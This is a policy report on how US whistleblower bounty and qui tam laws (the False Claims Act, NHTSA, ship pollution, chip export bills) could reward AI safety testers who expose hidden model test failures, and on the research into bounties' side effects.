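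The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects internal reports by forbidding a listed company to retaliate against an employee who tells a supervisor that they reasonably believe the company is deceiving shareholders. The tester who told only the board on March 1 and lost their job on April 15 could therefore bring a claim under that law, though it provides ordinary back pay rather than double.

A listed company does not have to publish every safety result. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading statements. A company breaks that rule if omitting a fact makes something it did say misleading. Other rules require listed companies to disclose particular matters, such as known trends likely to affect their financial results, and the SEC can penalise companies that don't. But a company that has said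 nothing about biological weapons tests could fail one and lawfully keep quiet, as long as no disclosure rule covers the result. An employee who reported the failed test to the SEC would then have no claim to an award.

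## How the False Claims Act lets insiders sue and share the recovery

If an AI company sells to the federal government and lies to it about a failed test, the False Claims Act lets an employee sue the company on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This is called a qui tam suit, and the person who brings it is called the relator. Congress passed the Act in 1863 to catch suppliers who cheated the Union army. In 1986, Senator Chuck Grassley, who later introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, led Congress in increasing the rewards.

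### From a sealed complaint to a share of the money

The relator files the complaint under seal, so neither the public nor the company can read it, and gives the government a written account of the evidence. The Justice Department then has sixty days to investigate and decide whether to take over the suit (Judge Willett, *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, 2026). Courts can extend the seal for good cause, often for years.

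If the government takes over the case, the relator receives 15 to 25% of the recovery. If it declines, the relator can continue alone and receive 25 to 30%. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim, meaning each false request for payment, such as an invoice. The Justice Department's 2025 adjustment set the penalty at $14,308 to $28,619 per claim.

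A relator can go to court whether or not the government acts, while someone whose tip the SEC ignores cannot bring the SEC's case. But the relator needs a lawyer, because courts generally don't let relators represent themselves. Most lawyers in this field work for a share of the award, so they turn down cases that are likely to recover little. The relator also can't expect to stay anonymous, since the court normally unseals the complaint once the government has decided whether to join the case.

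The seal is awkward for someone worried about an AI model. The Justice Department learns about the problem immediately, but its lawyers are looking for fraud, and the relator cannot discuss the suit in public while it is sealed. The company could release the model and replace it with a newer one before the seal is lifted.

The Act solves two problems that other AI whistleblowers face. The 2016 immunity for trade secrets covers sealed court filings, and a relator by definition reports a suspected violation of law. In *Green v. Northrop* (1995), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to enforce a release an employee had signed before the government knew of the allegations. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers would therefore probably not have blocked a later qui tam suit, though few people reading them without a lawyer would have known that.

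### The government can end the suit

A relator's right to continue alone is limited. In September 2020, Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, which ran trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, then contacted the Food and Drug Administration. Ventavia fired her the same day, saying she was not a "good fit".

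Jackson sued in January 2021. The government declined to take over the case but later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for evidence. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026. The government could likewise seek to dismiss an employee's suit over an AI model that the administration wants to use.

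Jackson also lost her claim for retaliation. The Act offers double back pay to workers punished for trying to stop false claims, including by complaining internally, but the courts found that she had not adequately alleged that she made such an effort or that Ventavia knew of it. A safety tester could easily make a similar mistake by writing only that a model is dangerous, because the company could say it never understood this as a complaint about fraud. The tester should also write that the company is misleading an agency that pays for the model.

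### What relators have collected

Relators filed 1,297 suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from the previous record of 980, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. These are the latest annual figures, and the next should appear in January.

| Fiscal 2025 | Settlements and judgments | Paid to relators |
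|---|---|---|
| Suits the government took over | $3.05 billion | $286 million |
| Suits it declined | $2.29 billion | $44 million |
| All qui tam suits | $5.34 billion | $330 million |

Relators received $330 million, more than five times the $60 million that the SEC awarded that year. But that was 6% of the qui tam total, below the Act's 15% minimum, and Paul Hastings' *DOJ Reports Historic False Claims Act Recovery in Fiscal Year 2025* notes that awards fell 31% from the year before.

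This doesn't mean the government has become less generous, because the Justice Department counts a judgment when a court enters it, while relators receive a share only of the money collected. The 2025 total includes a $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company. Janssen is appealing, and The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the government has collected none of the money.

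The longer record in the Justice Department's *Fraud Statistics* is a better guide. From October 1986 to September 2024, relators received about 17% of the money recovered in suits that the government took over and 24% in those it declined. Suits it took over produced 90% of all the money, so relators have reason to be discouraged when the government declines their case. The government may be good at choosing strong cases, but its investigators and authority presumably also help these suits succeed.

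Most of this money comes from health care. Only 41 of the 1,297 new suits mainly concerned the Defense Department, and relators in Defense Department cases received $24 million in 2025.

### The constitutional challenge in *Zafirov*

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, accused her employer and others of defrauding Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The government declined to take over the case, and she pursued it for several years. In September 2024, a federal judge in Florida dismissed it, ruling that the qui tam system was unconstitutional. The judge reasoned that relators exercise so much federal power that they are officers of the United States, whom only the president, a court or the head of a department may appoint.

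The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that a relator, unlike an officer, does not hold a "continuing position established by law". Every other federal appeals court to decide the question had also upheld the system. The defendants had until November 30 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to Sievert, Harris and colleagues (2026), and there is no public sign that they did.

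The Eleventh Circuit sent two other arguments back to the trial judge, both about whether the Constitution gives the president alone the power to enforce federal law. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) predicts that the dispute will reach the Supreme Court, where three justices have expressed doubts about qui tam suits. Janssen raises the issue in its own appeal. The court appointed a mediator, and the appeal was still pending in October.

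For now, an employee in California can rely on *Kelly v. Boeing* (1993), in which the appeals court for that region upheld the law letting relators sue. If the Supreme Court struck that law down, the government could still sue contractors, but relators could no longer act without the government. SEC awards should be safe from this challenge, because an SEC whistleblower supplies information and leaves the prosecution to the agency. That is a reason to model new bounties on the SEC's.

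### What would make an AI company liable

The company would first have to request federal money. Leading AI companies sell to the government. In mid-2025, the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company that sells through a cloud provider can also be liable, because the Act covers anyone who causes another business to submit a false claim.

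Next, the company must have said something false, or made its request for payment misleading by leaving something out. It must have known this or recklessly ignored the risk, so an honest mistake about a test result is not enough. As in a securities case, the statement usually has to be specific. A statement that outside testers had found no serious biological weapons risk could qualify if they had found one.

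The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could naturally influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called this standard demanding and said that if the government keeps paying when it knows a requirement has been broken, that is very strong evidence the requirement was not material. If an agency hears about the failed test and renews its licence anyway, the tester's case may be close to hopeless, though it could still survive because juries often decide materiality. Judges hearing the Janssen appeal questioned whether the company was giving continued payment too much weight, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Third Circuit Hears Oral Arguments in $1.6 Billion Johnson & Johnson Appeal*.

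### Cybersecurity cases as a precedent

No AI company appears to have paid a False Claims Act settlement over the safety of a frontier model. The nearest precedents are cases in which contractors allegedly misled agencies about cybersecurity.

| Company | Settlement | Whistleblower's award |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | $2.61 million (29%) |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | $8.4 million | $1.51 million (18%) |
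| Illumina, 2025 | $9.8 million | $1.9 million (19%) |
| Honeywell Aerospace, 2026 | $2.04 million | $375,823 (18%) |

The Illumina case most resembles one an AI company might face, because the alleged fault was in the product. According to GRC Report's *DOJ Cracks Down on Cyber Lapses*, Illumina sold genetic sequencing machines with known security weaknesses to federal agencies for seven years, and the government accused it of falsely claiming to meet recognised standards. Illumina did not admit liability. An AI company could face a similar claim if it sold agencies a model with a known way around its safeguards while certifying that it had fixed all such flaws.

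The case against MORSECORP, a defence contractor, is closer to a dispute over test results. The company told the Defense Department that it had scored 104 out of 110 on a security assessment. A consultant later put the score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct the score it had reported. It paid $4.6 million and admitted some of the facts, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. An AI safety score would be harder to litigate, because experts disagree more about what such tests measure, but a company that reported one number while its own files contained another would find it hard to defend the discrepancy.

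Aerojet's whistleblower received the largest percentage because he litigated the case himself after the government declined to take it over. He filed in 2015 and waited nearly seven years for the $2.61 million reported in Mark A. Strauss Law's *Defense Contractor Pays $9M to Settle False Claims Act Whistleblower Lawsuit*. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) reports an award to Rachel Tenney, who sued Honeywell, that equals about eight months of the illustrative employee's pay.

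The sums may be rising slowly. In November 2026, the aerospace contractor ILC paid $13 million over security requirements in contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*, calls this a record. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reports that ILC's parent company said it had fixed the problems before settling and admitted no liability.

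### A $10 million loss and a one-dollar licence

Suppose agencies pay an AI company $40 million on fifty invoices, and the company has lied about the model's security. Because the agencies did receive a working model, a court might value it at $30 million and put their loss at $10 million.

Now suppose the company charges each agency $1. This price is realistic, because the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, announced $1 deals with both OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025. If twenty agencies each pay one invoice and the model is worthless, they lose $20 in total. Both calculations assume a penalty of $20,000 per invoice.

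| | $10 million loss | $1 licences |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the loss | $30 million | $60 |
| Penalties | $1 million | $400,000 |
| Total the company pays | $31 million | $400,060 |
| Relator's share if the government takes over | $4.65 million to $7.75 million | $60,000 to $100,000 |
| Relator's share if it declines | $7.75 million to $9.3 million | $100,000 to $120,000 |

A relator awarded 20% of the larger judgment would receive $6.2 million and keep about $4.1 million after paying a lawyer a third, roughly twice the value of the vested shares held by the employee in the example. A settlement would pay less, since companies often settle for about double the loss.

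A relator who continues alone gets a higher percentage but may still end up with less money. With a share of 27.5% instead of a typical 20%, the relator comes out ahead only if the chance of winning alone is at least 73% of what it would be with the government's help. Little of the money has come from declined suits, so many relators would probably do worse alone.

Under the $1 licences, even the largest award is less than three months of the illustrative employee's pay. If the company sent one invoice for all twenty agencies, the award would be $3,000 to $6,000, and the employee would struggle to find a lawyer. A company that gave the model away would not have requested payment, so there would normally be no false claim.

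Penalties can be very large when a company makes many claims. Janssen owes $360 million in tripled damages and $1.28 billion in penalties on nearly 160,000 claims, about $8,000 each, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026). The pharmacy company CVS faces a $165 million penalty in a case where the jury found no damages, according to Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit, CVS Take Aim at Big False Claims Act Judgments* (2025). But those cases concern prescriptions, each of which generates a separate claim, while a software licence may generate one invoice a year.

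An AI company could also argue that $400,000 in penalties for a $20 loss is an unconstitutionally excessive fine, but it might well lose. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a judgment of about $1.18 million over 214 false claims that cost Medicare $755.

### Dangers that cost the Treasury nothing

The Act can cover some dangerous conduct that no other law prohibits. Suppose an agency's contract requires the company to disclose every biological weapons test its model fails, and the company hides one. Even if releasing the model is lawful, hiding the failure to get paid may violate the Act, and the tester could sue. If the company told the agency the truth, the tester would get no award, just as with disclosures to investors, but at least one part of the government would know about the danger.

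Agencies could create more cases like this by making disclosure of test results an express condition of payment. The government already uses contract conditions to pursue aims other than value for money. In April 2026, IBM paid about $17 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that its diversity programmes broke anti-discrimination terms in federal contracts. A contract for a $1 licence could also state the model's market value, which would give a relator some basis for claiming a larger loss, though a court might still refuse to count money the government never spent.

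Even under a well-written contract, the award depends on how much the agency paid, not on how dangerous the model is, much as an SEC award depends on the size of the penalty. If the company sells the model only to businesses and the public, it has made no claim for federal money, so the tester can't bring a qui tam suit.

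## Rewards for reporting physical dangers and smuggled chips

Securities law and the False Claims Act mainly reward people who report financial fraud. Other American laws reward people who report dangerous cars and polluting ships, and a bill in Congress would do the same for smuggled AI chips. These schemes are closer to what an AI safety tester might need, but they too pay only when a company has broken a legal duty and the government has collected a fine.

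### What the vehicle-safety programme pays for

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the safety of cars sold in the United States. Since December 2015, it has been able to reward employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships for reporting safety problems. The report must concern a defect, a breach of a safety standard or a failure to give NHTSA legally required information, and the problem must be likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. If the report leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, NHTSA may pay 10 to 30% of what the government collects.

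American car law suits a bounty well because a carmaker that learns of a safety defect must report it and recall the cars, even if the design met every specific standard. An engineer can therefore earn an award for exposing a danger that no specific rule covered, if the company hid it or acted too late.

Congress told NHTSA to write rules for the programme by June 2017. NHTSA published them in December 2024, then delayed enforcing them until March 20, 2025, while the new administration reviewed pending regulations, according to Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA Adopts Final Rule to Formalize its Whistleblower Program* (2025). According to the full text in the Federal Register (2024), the rules cover former workers and people employed abroad. Workers must first use their company's internal reporting system if it protects them from retaliation. They can skip this step if they reasonably expect retaliation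 anyway or believe the company already knows, or if NHTSA finds another good reason to excuse them.

Hyundai asked NHTSA to make whistleblowers wait a fixed period after reporting internally before approaching the agency. NHTSA refused, reasoning that a company can fix a problem just as quickly when the regulator also knows about it. The same reasoning applies to an AI company with a dangerous model.

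Other parts of the rules are less generous. NHTSA can refuse to pay someone who meets every condition. Compensation paid to victims and fines under other laws, such as the one against wire fraud, don't count towards an award. The programme protects confidentiality only for people whose information concerns a sufficiently serious danger. A similar rule would be a problem for AI testers, who often can't tell how serious a danger is until someone investigates it.

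### The Hyundai engineer

In 2015, after more than two decades at Hyundai, Kim Gwang-ho joined the team that handles recall decisions. According to Constantine Cannon, the law firm that later represented him, the team traced failures in the company's Theta II engine to its design and recommended a full recall. The engines could stall at high speed or catch fire. Hyundai recalled about half a million Sonata sedans that year and blamed a manufacturing fault.

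Kim raised his concerns inside the company, which rebuffed him. In August 2016 he flew to Washington and gave NHTSA 250 pages of internal documents about the engine and nine other faults. Jin (2017), in *Blowing the whistle in South Korea*, reported that Hyundai fired him that November for allegedly leaking trade secrets to the media. Police raided his home in February 2017. He lived on savings and loans until that spring, when a ruling under South Korea's whistleblower law got him his job back. Hyundai contested the ruling. Prosecutors eventually dropped the criminal case against him, but his lawyers said in 2021 that he had been unable to find another job.

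NHTSA opened its investigations in May 2017, nine months after Kim's visit. It concluded that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had recalled more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and had given the agency inaccurate information. The companies settled in November 2020 and paid in January 2021. NHTSA announced Kim's award of $24.3 million in November 2021, more than five years after his visit.

The companies had agreed to penalties of $210 million, but much of that was not an immediate payment to the government. NHTSA's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award* divides it as follows:

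| Part of the penalty | Amount | Effect on Kim's award |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid to the government | $81 million | He received 30%, the maximum |
| Money the companies had to spend on safety work | $56 million | 30% of anything they later had to pay the government instead |
| Money due only if the companies broke the law or the agreement again | $73 million | NHTSA postponed a decision |

Kim argued that the safety spending should count towards his award, which would have raised it to $41.1 million. NHTSA replied that it could pay only a share of money it had collected. Congress gave the programme no fund, so each award comes out of the penalty in that case. NHTSA also wanted to stay free to negotiate settlements that improve safety. This is reasonable, but it sets the public's interest against the whistleblower's. If an AI company agreed to spend $50 million on better safeguards instead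 of paying a fine, the public might be safer, but the person who reported the danger would get nothing.

The prospect of an award influenced Kim. He told Reuters that he had learned about the American law from Hyundai's own training, and that the money he expected outweighed what he had to sacrifice (Inquirer, *Hyundai Motor whistleblower receives $24 million, plans to help others speak up*, 2021). He took a large gamble, since in 2016 the programme had no detailed rules and had never paid anyone.

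Kim also said he wanted to correct wrongdoing, and mixed motives seem to be common. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found moral motives in at least 87% of their cases and financial ones in 27%, although rewards were rarely available. They drew their cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, so their sample can't show how many people stayed silent because nobody would pay them. They recommend that AI whistleblowers receive a share of the sanctions, perhaps 10 to 30%.

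An award would have to be large to cover a wait as long as Kim's. If the illustrative employee spent five and a quarter years without work, they would lose about $2.9 million in salary and new equity. To recover that after paying a lawyer a third of the award, they would need about $4.4 million before tax. The government would have to collect nearly $15 million to award that much if it paid the maximum 30% of what it collected, or $44 million if it paid 10%.

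Kim's award was still the only one NHTSA had made when it published its final rules, according to TAF Coalition's *Life Is a Highway*. One payment in nine years is a poor record for a programme that depends on people trusting it. The lack of final rules probably discouraged some people from reporting, and the $1 million threshold excludes smaller cases from awards.

### Sailors who report pollution

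The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships offers a larger share, letting a court give up to half of a criminal fine to people whose information led to the conviction. A fine of any size can lead to an award, so a $500,000 fine could produce a $250,000 award, but the judge may also give nothing.

Most cases concern oily water that collects in a ship's engine room. An international treaty requires the crew to filter this water before pumping it into the sea, or to keep it for disposal on land. They must also log what they did with it in an oil record book. Treatment takes time and money, so some engineers fit a "magic pipe" that bypasses the filter. At sea, usually only the crew can see the dumping.

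A typical whistleblower photographs or films the pipe with a phone and copies the tank measurements, which may not match the official record. When the ship reaches an American port, they give the evidence to Coast Guard inspectors, who can look for the pipe and question the crew. In 2013, a newly hired Princess Cruises engineer reported a magic pipe to the British authorities. Senior engineers had it removed, but investigators obtained photographs from before and after. The company agreed in 2016 to pay $40 million, and a court later awarded the engineer $1 million.

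The United States can prosecute a foreign ship for arriving in an American port with a false record book, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *United States v. Jho* (2008), but it usually can't prosecute the ship for dumping oil far from the American coast. A sailor's reward for reporting the dumping therefore often depends on the false record rather than the pollution. AI law is developing in a similar way, since few rules forbid a dangerous release but some now forbid lying about one.

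These rewards can change a sailor's life. Twelve crew members shared $5.25 million, or $437,500 each, after the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group agreed to pay $37 million in a case that ended in 2007. An able seafarer earning the international minimum, now about $690 a month in basic pay, would need almost 53 years to earn $437,500. The illustrative AI employee earns the same amount in a little over nine months. A reward equal to 53 years of that employee's cash salary would be nearly $15 million.

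Sailors who seek these rewards take serious risks. Prosecutors may need them to stay in the United States as witnesses for months, and the agencies that hire crews can quietly stop offering them work. Some also have to keep working beside the officers they plan to report until the ship reaches port.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by sending chips through other countries. People who notice the smuggling are more likely to work for a server reseller, a shipping agent or a foreign data centre than for a frontier AI company. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them for reporting it to the Commerce Department.

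The bill largely copies the SEC's programme. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) sets awards at 10 to 30% of the fine collected, with no $1 million threshold. People who aren't US citizens could qualify, which matters because much of the evidence is abroad. Whistleblowers could report anonymously, though the department could require their name before paying. The limits on awards to compliance and audit staff are much like the SEC's, including the 120-day wait.

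The department would have sixty days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would then have to update the whistleblower at least every ninety days. Smugglers can move a shipment in much less than sixty days, but the deadline would at least prevent a tip from sitting unread for a year.

Fines from cases that depended on whistleblowers would go into a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund. The fund would pay the awards and the programme's running costs, and could support other export enforcement once the department had paid all outstanding awards. At the end of the year, any remaining money not reserved for expected awards would go to the Treasury. The department would have to cover the start-up costs from its existing budget.

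Awards could be very large, but they would depend on the fines collected. The disk-drive maker Seagate agreed in 2023 to pay $300 million over its sales to the Chinese company Huawei, and a whistleblower in such a case would receive $30 million to $90 million as the company paid its instalments. If a shell company paid $1 million and then vanished, the award would be at most $300,000. If officials seized the chips but never collected a fine, the whistleblower would apparently get nothing, because the bill mentions rewards for information that leads to forfeited property but its payment rules refer only to fines.

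The bill would also entitle victims of retaliation to double back pay, but it doesn't mention equity. Its wording repeats a weakness in Dodd-Frank. The bill forbids punishing a whistleblower for reporting to an employer, but defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the department. Under the reasoning in *Digital Realty*, an employee who had told only their manager might have no protection. Deleting the definition from the retaliation clause, or extending it to people who report internally, would fix this.

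The Senate passed the bill without objection on May 20, 2026. A House committee approved a companion bill in April, but the full House had not voted on it by early June, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). Senate passage is the last confirmed step as of December 2026. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless the House passes it first.

### Which AI duties could support a reward

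AI companies could now be fined for breaching some duties. California's SB 53 has rules on safety frameworks and false statements, and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which is similar, is due to take effect in January 2027. In Europe, breaches of the AI Act's duties on systemic risk could also lead to fines.

| Law | Breach that an insider could expose | Maximum fine | Reward |
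|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Ignored framework, hidden incident or false statement | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act | Similar breaches | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | None |
| EU AI Act | Failure to assess or reduce a systemic risk | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| US export controls | Illegal sale of AI chips | About $370,000 or twice the value of the sale, whichever is higher | 10 to 30% if the chips bill passes |

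Simply adding a bounty to SB 53 would achieve little. A single maximum fine is $1 million, and the SEC and NHTSA pay awards only when penalties exceed that amount. Without such a threshold, a 30% award would be $300,000. An award of half the fine, which the ship-pollution law allows, would be $500,000, less than one year of the illustrative employee's pay.

European fines are large enough to fund rewards. A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $150 million, and a reward of 10 to 30% of that would be $15 million to $45 million. *Whistleblowing in Focus* (Mainoo and Mukhi, 2026) describes the anonymous channel that the European Commission opened in November 2025 for reports about the AI Act. So the EU already has the duty, the fine and the means of reporting, but it doesn't pay for reports.

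Many dangers would still fall outside these laws. Suppose the company in the biological weapons example published a framework that forbids releasing any model that fails the test. If it releases the model anyway, it has broken SB 53, and the tester could earn a bounty. But SB 53 lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. If the company weakened the framework and then released the model without lying about it, California probably couldn't fine it, though the release might still break European law.

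A duty modelled on car recalls would cover more of these cases. An AI company that learned its model posed an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury would have to tell the government and fix or withdraw the model. The tester could then earn an award if the company hid the result. Regulators would find this duty harder to apply to AI than to cars, because engineers can agree that a seized engine is defective, while experts often disagree about how much a model would help someone make a weapon.

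Even with this duty, there would be no reward for warnings like Jacob Coxon's, which concerned a race between companies rather than a defect in one model. A tester who persuaded the company to fix the danger promptly would also get nothing. If Hyundai had accepted the full recall that Kim's team recommended in 2015, drivers would have been safer sooner, but Kim would have had no fine to claim a share of.

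## Whether paying for reports weakens internal reporting or attracts poor claims

Critics of bounties predict three harms, any of which could occur without the others. They expect employees to go straight to the government instead of first telling their employer, although Kim Gwang-ho told Hyundai about the faults in its engines before he flew to Washington. They also argue that money will attract weak or invented claims, and that it will displace the moral motives that already lead some people to report wrongdoing without pay.

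### Whether employees bypass the company

A company that fixes a problem after an internal complaint may never have to pay the fine that an award depends on. An employee who hopes for $8 million from the SEC therefore has a reason to keep quiet at work, collect evidence and let the violation continue. If the employee does that, the company loses its best chance to stop the harm early.

Most of the whistleblowers researchers have studied went to their company first anyway. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, interviewed 26 of the 42 relators in 17 federal cases that drug companies settled between 2001 and 2009. Twenty-two had worked for the company they accused, and 18 of them had first complained to a superior, filed an internal complaint or both. Twelve of the 22 said managers had dismissed their concerns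 and ordered them to do as they were told.

Larger counts show the same pattern. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting*, a summary of research by the legal scholar Masaki Iwasaki, cites a survey of 107 employees who filed qui tam suits between 2007 and 2010, 96 of whom had first raised the matter internally. It also cites SEC figures from 2017 showing that about 83% of the current and former employees who won awards had reported internally or understood that a supervisor or the compliance department already knew. AIWI puts the 2021 figure at about three quarters.

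The SEC's 83% includes people who told nobody at work because they thought the company knew, and the qui tam survey came from the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for rewards. The figures still show that a bounty doesn't stop most successful whistleblowers from reporting to their company first. The more basic problem is that everyone in these samples could hope for an award, so we can't tell how many more would have reported internally without one.

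In *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, Iwasaki (2025) tried to measure that difference by surveying 315 American adults. Respondents imagined being an assistant manager at a carmaker that was illegally leaving a pollution-control device off its new cars. Their supervisor had ignored the problem. They could either tell the compliance department immediately or spend about four weeks gathering enough evidence to interest a regulator.

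More than four in five respondents said they would probably report internally. Iwasaki then asked how large a reward for going to the regulator would deter them from doing so, if they would lose the reward when the company fixed the problem. A reward of $200,000 would have deterred 29% of those willing to report internally, or about 76 people. Of the 78 people who would not otherwise have gone to the regulator, it would have persuaded 57 to go. More than half of the whole sample said they would report internally first, whatever the reward.

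Subtracting one group from the other would be wrong, because someone who skips the compliance department may still go to the regulator. The respondents earned 60 cents each for a short online survey and had no job at stake. Iwasaki chose $200,000 as a modest reward because it was about three times the median American household's annual income. But it is about four months' pay for the illustrative employee, who would presumably need far more to be tempted to report or to bypass the company.

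Iwasaki's earlier economic model predicts that internal reporting rises and then falls as the reward grows. If the reward is very small, managers can ignore internal reports because they know the employee probably won't bother to build a case for a regulator. Employees then have little reason to report internally. A moderate reward makes the threat of an outside report credible, so managers start to listen. But if the reward is very large, an employee would give up too much money by letting the company fix the problem.

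Companies could also respond to large rewards by telling their staff less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model by a researcher named Zheng, in which very high rewards reduce whistleblowing because employees no longer receive the information they need to report a problem. An AI company could easily do this by showing the results of an AI system's biological weapons test to five people instead of fifty. Neither model gives a dollar figure at which rewards start to cause harm.

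According to Iwasaki, there is little empirical research on what happened to internal reporting after the Dodd-Frank Act created the SEC's awards in 2010. Iwasaki does cite a 2023 study by Wiedman and Zhu to support the idea that the threat of outside reports makes compliance departments more responsive. Employees also have reasons unrelated to bounties for not reporting internally. In a survey of American employees that Iwasaki cites, 59% of those who had not reported misconduct internally expected no corrective action, 46% feared retaliation and 39% doubted that they would stay anonymous. A company can address all of these concerns whether or not the government pays bounties.

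### The Justice Department's 120-day window

The Justice Department has tried to design a reward that also gives companies a reason to act on internal reports. In August 2024 it began a pilot programme that pays for information about certain corporate crimes, such as foreign bribery, if the information leads to the forfeiture of more than $1 million in criminal proceeds. An award can reach 30% of the first $100 million forfeited, with a lower rate above that, but the department can decide to pay nothing.

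According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a company that receives an internal complaint can report itself to the department and earn a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it. It must report as soon as reasonably practicable and within 120 days. It must also meet the department's other conditions, which include cooperating and correcting the problem. The company can qualify even if the whistleblower reports to the department first.

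Suppose an employee tells an AI company's lawyers on March 1 that a manager has bribed a foreign official to win a data-centre contract, and takes the same evidence to the Justice Department on March 20. The company still has until June 29 at the latest to report itself and get the benefit of the window. Its lawyers therefore have to investigate an internal complaint quickly, even if they doubt it.

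Debevoise warns that the programme could also encourage people to go straight to the department. The department pays only for information it doesn't already have, so an employee may want to report before the company does. The pilot reduces this risk by letting someone who reports internally stay eligible for an award if they also report to the department within 120 days. The SEC has a similar rule. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

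Like the other bounties, the programme would not help a tester whose company lawfully releases a dangerous model. Its 120-day period would also suit fraud better than safety. A company can spend that long investigating an old bribe without making the harm much worse, but it is far too long if a dangerous model is due for release in a week.

### Whether money attracts weak claims

Sending a tip takes little effort, and a successful one can pay millions of dollars, so people may submit weak claims in the hope of getting lucky, or exaggerate what they have seen. Each weak claim takes up investigators' time, and if a false one succeeds, an innocent company is punished. Agencies do receive many useless tips, including the thousands that two people have sent the SEC.

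More importantly, rewards may also bring in more good information. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) summarises their finding that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in sectors where they could earn rewards under the False Claims Act, and 14% elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the stronger incentive led to more frivolous suits.

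The gap may overstate the effect of money because the Act mattered most in health care, where employees may also find fraud easier to see or feel a stronger duty to patients. The sample also leaves out undiscovered frauds.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) looked more directly at the quality of claims, using records of suits filed under the False Claims Act. Stronger financial incentives led to more suits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. Those shares would probably have fallen if money mainly attracted weak claims. A settlement doesn't prove that a company broke the law, because the company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial, but the government has little reason to spend years investigating a case it thinks is weak.

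Rewards may also prevent fraud. The National Whistleblower Center cites a 2019 study of Medicare fraud by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis, which found that the deterrent value of whistleblower cases was more than six times the amount they recovered. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied accounting fraud by comparing companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowing by the Dodd-Frank Act with companies already exposed to it through state laws. They estimated that the Act reduced the likelihood of fraud by about 12 to 22%.

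### How false reports weaken compliance

Even if most paid reports are honest, some people will lie. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015) models an employer that decides whether to break the law and an employee who may report a violation, truthfully or falsely. False reports reduce compliance because they might succeed. If companies often pay fines for things they didn't do, they gain less by obeying the law.

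Suppose a company could save $20 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine for skipping it is $100 million. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the company's choice depends on the chance that a report leads to a fine.

| | False reports never succeed | False reports often succeed | Same, with a larger reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fine if it skips the test | 50% | 50% | 70% |
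| Chance of a fine if it runs the test | 0% | 35% | 40% |
| Expected cost of skipping, after the $20 million saving | $30 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Expected cost of obeying | Nothing | $35 million | $40 million |
| Cheaper choice | Obey | Skip | Obey |

The company obeys only if skipping the test raises its chance of a fine by more than 20 percentage points, because the saving is 20% of the fine. The difference is 50 points in the first column but 15 in the second, where a company that runs the test would expect to pay more than one that skips it. However many false reports are filed, the company stays in the first column if investigators always reject them, but a single persuasive lie could move it to the second.

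The last column shows an odd result of Givati's model. When false reports sometimes succeed, the best response may be a larger reward, because it can bring in more true reports than false ones. In the example, the larger reward raises the difference to 30 points. But if false reports succeed too often, a reward large enough to deter the company would also attract so many of them that, Givati concludes, the government should pay nothing.

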